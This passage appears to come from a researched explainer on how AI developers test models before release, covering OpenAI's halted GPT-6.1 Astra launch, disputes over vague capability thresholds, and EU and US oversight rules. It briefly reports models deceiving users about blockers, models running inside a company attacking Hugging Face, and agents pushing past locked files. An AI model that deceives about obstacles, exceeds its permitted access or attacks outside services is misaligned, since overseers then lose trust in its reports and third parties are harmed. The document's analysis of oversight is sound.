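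The model was better at finishing difficult tasks, which may be connected to its faults. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that developers have to balance keeping a model within its limits against avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. An agent needs to stop at some locked files to be safe, but stopping to ask about every one would make it useless. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline.

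In this case a developer's own tests stopped a release, which Feffer and colleagues didn't find in any of their six red-teaming exercises. OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day, and the company has often used it to launch products, so OpenAI gave up an obvious chance to launch the model. But OpenAI said publicly only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and press reports of the decision don't give the scores or the bar. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-6.1 narrowly missed a fixed standard or OpenAI's managers felt uneasy about the results.

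The decision also applied only to public release. LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. A strict release standard would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from models running inside the company.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which is similar to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2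 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development. So the delay of nearly two months did not lead to a less powerful model.

### Are the thresholds too vague?

Critics object that developers' thresholds are often so loose that the developer can decide what they mean after seeing the results. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on his blog thezvi, makes this objection about Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. He argues that Anthropic collects a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up, and then judges by "vibes" whether the model has crossed a threshold.

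Mowshowitz's first example is biology. Anthropic had teams of experts work on difficult biological tasks with the help of Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its higher biological threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have changed that conclusion. He makes the same complaint about its cybersecurity threshold.

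Mowshowitz's other main example is an Anthropic threshold that concerns whether AI doubles the speed of the company's AI research. He cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When the estimate was recalculated 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. Anthropic still said it believed that its use of the model did not double its progress. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic couldn't rule out a doubling on these figures and should have treated the threshold as reached.

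The threshold doesn't specify whether the best estimate has to reach 2 or whether a substantial chance of 2 is enough, so the figures can be read either way. The best estimate is below 2, as are about two-thirds of the recalculations, but the other third are 2 or higher. A developer could specify the rule in one sentence before testing. For a severe risk, NIST's advice about margins of safety favours counting a substantial chance as enough.

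The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had reached this threshold after all. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, because its policy covers expected as well as observed progress. Mowshowitz thinks the current model had already reached it. Either way, the system card would have given readers the wrong impression about whether the company had reached the threshold.

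Developers have good reasons for wanting some room for judgement. Tests can be wrong, and a fixed threshold doesn't account for a flaw that the team discovers halfway through. A rule that no score may fall would have blocked GPT-5.6 because of its gore score, even though other scores improved. Clymer and colleagues also warn that very cautious tests may "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. Jain's remarks about laziness suggest that some faults are tied to useful qualities, so the developer has to balance the two.

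Mowshowitz accepts that judgement leads to good decisions most of the time. But outsiders can't distinguish good judgement from commercial pressure unless the developer has said in advance what would change its mind. A developer can do this and still keep its discretion if it publishes a threshold, with a rule for dealing with uncertainty, and explains any later decision to release a model that fails. People could then see how often it makes exceptions.

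### Who requires or checks the tests?

In the United States, NIST's guideline on misuse is voluntary, and its second draft leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. A developer could therefore follow all of the draft's advice and still release a model that others consider too dangerous. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy asked NIST to add recommendations on risk thresholds. NIST published the draft in January 2025 and took comments until 15 March. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists it as still in consultation.

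Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, which includes running and documenting adversarial tests to identify and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could begin enforcing it a year later, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

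The Act doesn't say how much testing is enough. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is more specific, though signing it is voluntary and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to define in advance which risks they will accept, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. They must also use independent outside evaluators in most cases and send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office. The Code partly answers Mowshowitz's objection, but developers still write their own criteria.

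The American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made a looser promise on 29 September 2026, when they signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to press reports. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Government institutes also test models. The American one, at NIST, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is also charged with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which may make other countries less willing to rely on its findings. Its British counterpart, AISI, can't block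 a release. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that the institute did not intend its evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe".

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could see more than an institute that gets a model for a few weeks. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having them, and OpenAI promised to do the same. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.2 shows why access matters. METR tested an early version and thought the model unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's AI research, but it relied partly on Anthropic's reports of how the model performed on internal tasks. Mowshowitz suspects that METR could run few tests of its own and describes the evidence it relied on as close to anecdote.

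These arrangements give the shop little help. The EU's testing duty falls on the developer of the underlying model, and the institutes look for risks involving weapons and large cyberattacks. If the refund agent gives a customer's address to a stranger, the shop may have to answer to a data protection regulator, but only afterwards. Before the launch, only the shop's own testers check for this kind of leak.
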